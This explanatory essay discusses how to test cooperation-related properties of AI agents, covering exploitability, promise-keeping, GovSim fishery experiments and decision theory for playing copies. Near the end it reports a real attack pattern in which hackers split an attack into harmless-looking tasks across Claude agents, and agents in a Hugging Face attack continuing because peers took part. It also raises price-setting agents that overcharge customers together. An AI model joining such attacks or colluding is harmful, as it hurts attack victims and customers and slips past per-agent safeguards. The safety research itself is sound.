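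To test exploitability, the tester can pair the agent with a partner that defects in all ten rounds. Against this partner, always defecting earns 10 points, tit-for-tat earns 9, and always cooperating earns nothing. A simple measure of exploitability is the number of points the agent loses before it starts defecting. In its research priorities, the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas.

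To test prediction, the tester can show the agent the record of a match between two other players, ask for the probability of each possible next move, and compare these probabilities with what the players did. A second test should check whether the agent uses its predictions when it chooses its own moves. GPT-4 at first failed to do this in the Battle of the Sexes.

Testing whether an agent keeps its promises requires comparing runs in which it promises to deliver something with an equal number in which it only says that delivery is possible. In both, a better offer then arrives, and the agent learns that the first customer would never find out why a delivery failed. If the agent delivers much more often after promising, the promise probably made the difference. The tester should also give the agent chances to make promises it can't keep, because Tilli's definition of trustworthiness includes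 not making such promises.

An agent that does well on all four tests should cooperate with reliable partners and stop cooperating with unreliable ones. A tester can write down this prediction and then check it in a game that the tests did not use.

### From a property to an outcome

Tilli's example of the first kind of research comes from GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of universalising an action, or asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The fisheries and other resources then lasted four months longer on average, and the gain rose by 29 units.

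Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per set-up. Smaller models failed without the added sentence, while large models could fish sustainably with or without it.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from universalising, because the added sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, which many of them couldn't calculate. A better experiment would give some agents only the limit and ask each of the others only what would happen if everyone fished as much as that agent planned to. Because the added sentence supplied the reasoning, the existing result also doesn't show whether an agent would think this way by itself.

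Another GovSim experiment changed one agent's motives. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, the four agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The effect of one selfish agent therefore depends partly on the others' ability to defend a norm, another property on the list.

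### Measuring how agents reason about their copies

For the second kind of research, Tilli cites a set of questions by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents will choose. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same agent is one example. Suppose the copies make the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's would calculate:

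- cooperating: 3r
- defecting: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better if r is above five sevenths, or about 71 percent. Evidential decision theory recommends this way of reasoning. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so an agent should defect because its choice can't change its copy's. An agent that reasons evidentially may cooperate with its copy without caring about it, which is another possible explanation for cooperation in experiments where a model knows it is playing itself.

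According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current question set, DTBench, has 407 capability questions with correct answers, on which guessing would score 40 percent. It also has 130 questions about attitudes, which have no correct answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives a sample attitude question, in which two exact copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma and the model has to say what the first should do. The paper also connects the questions to the first kind of research. It measures how similar two agents are by how often their answers match, and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

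The two groups of questions need to be interpreted separately. Anthropic includes the capability questions in an index of conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about problems whose answers are hard to verify. A high score therefore partly reflects general ability, and a model can understand both theories without following either. The attitude questions come closer to measuring a propensity, but a model that recommends cooperating with a copy may not cooperate when it plays one. A tester could check whether a model's answers predict its moves by asking it these questions and then having it play its copy.

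### What separate tests can miss

Tilli concedes that the approach may depend heavily on how researchers define the properties, and asks whether past results would become obsolete if an important property turned out to be missing. The four tests above, for example, cover only the agent and its partner, so two price-setting agents could pass them all and still overcharge their customers.

The properties also overlap. An agent that can't model its partner will struggle to communicate credibly, and how easily others can exploit it depends on what it assumes about strangers. Any two of the 27 properties might affect each other, which makes 351 pairs, far too many to study in detail.

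Property tests also depend on wording. The three GovSim scenarios have the same mathematics, yet models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because it involves only one quantity. Short tests make it easier to try many wordings, but they don't solve the problem if whether an agent keeps its promises depends mainly on the wording.

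The most serious difficulty is that groups of agents can behave differently from their members. Anderson describes hackers who divided an attack into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, so that no agent had to accept the whole plan. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues formally that a system can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe, but doesn't establish how often this happens.

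Influence within a group can also be helpful. When Curvo and colleagues put different models in the same fishery, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. Testing the weaker models alone would not have shown this.

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (Tilli, 2026), a later workshop version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Tilli had already accepted in the original post that simulations could be a valuable complement, because they can confirm whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. A tester might measure several agents' altruism, exploitability and promise-keeping, predict how long they will keep a fishery going, and then run GovSim. If the prediction fails, the tester knows that the list of properties is incomplete or that the properties interact unexpectedly. Even if it succeeds, the result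 may not hold for groups much larger than GovSim's five agents, such as the group that attacked Hugging Face.
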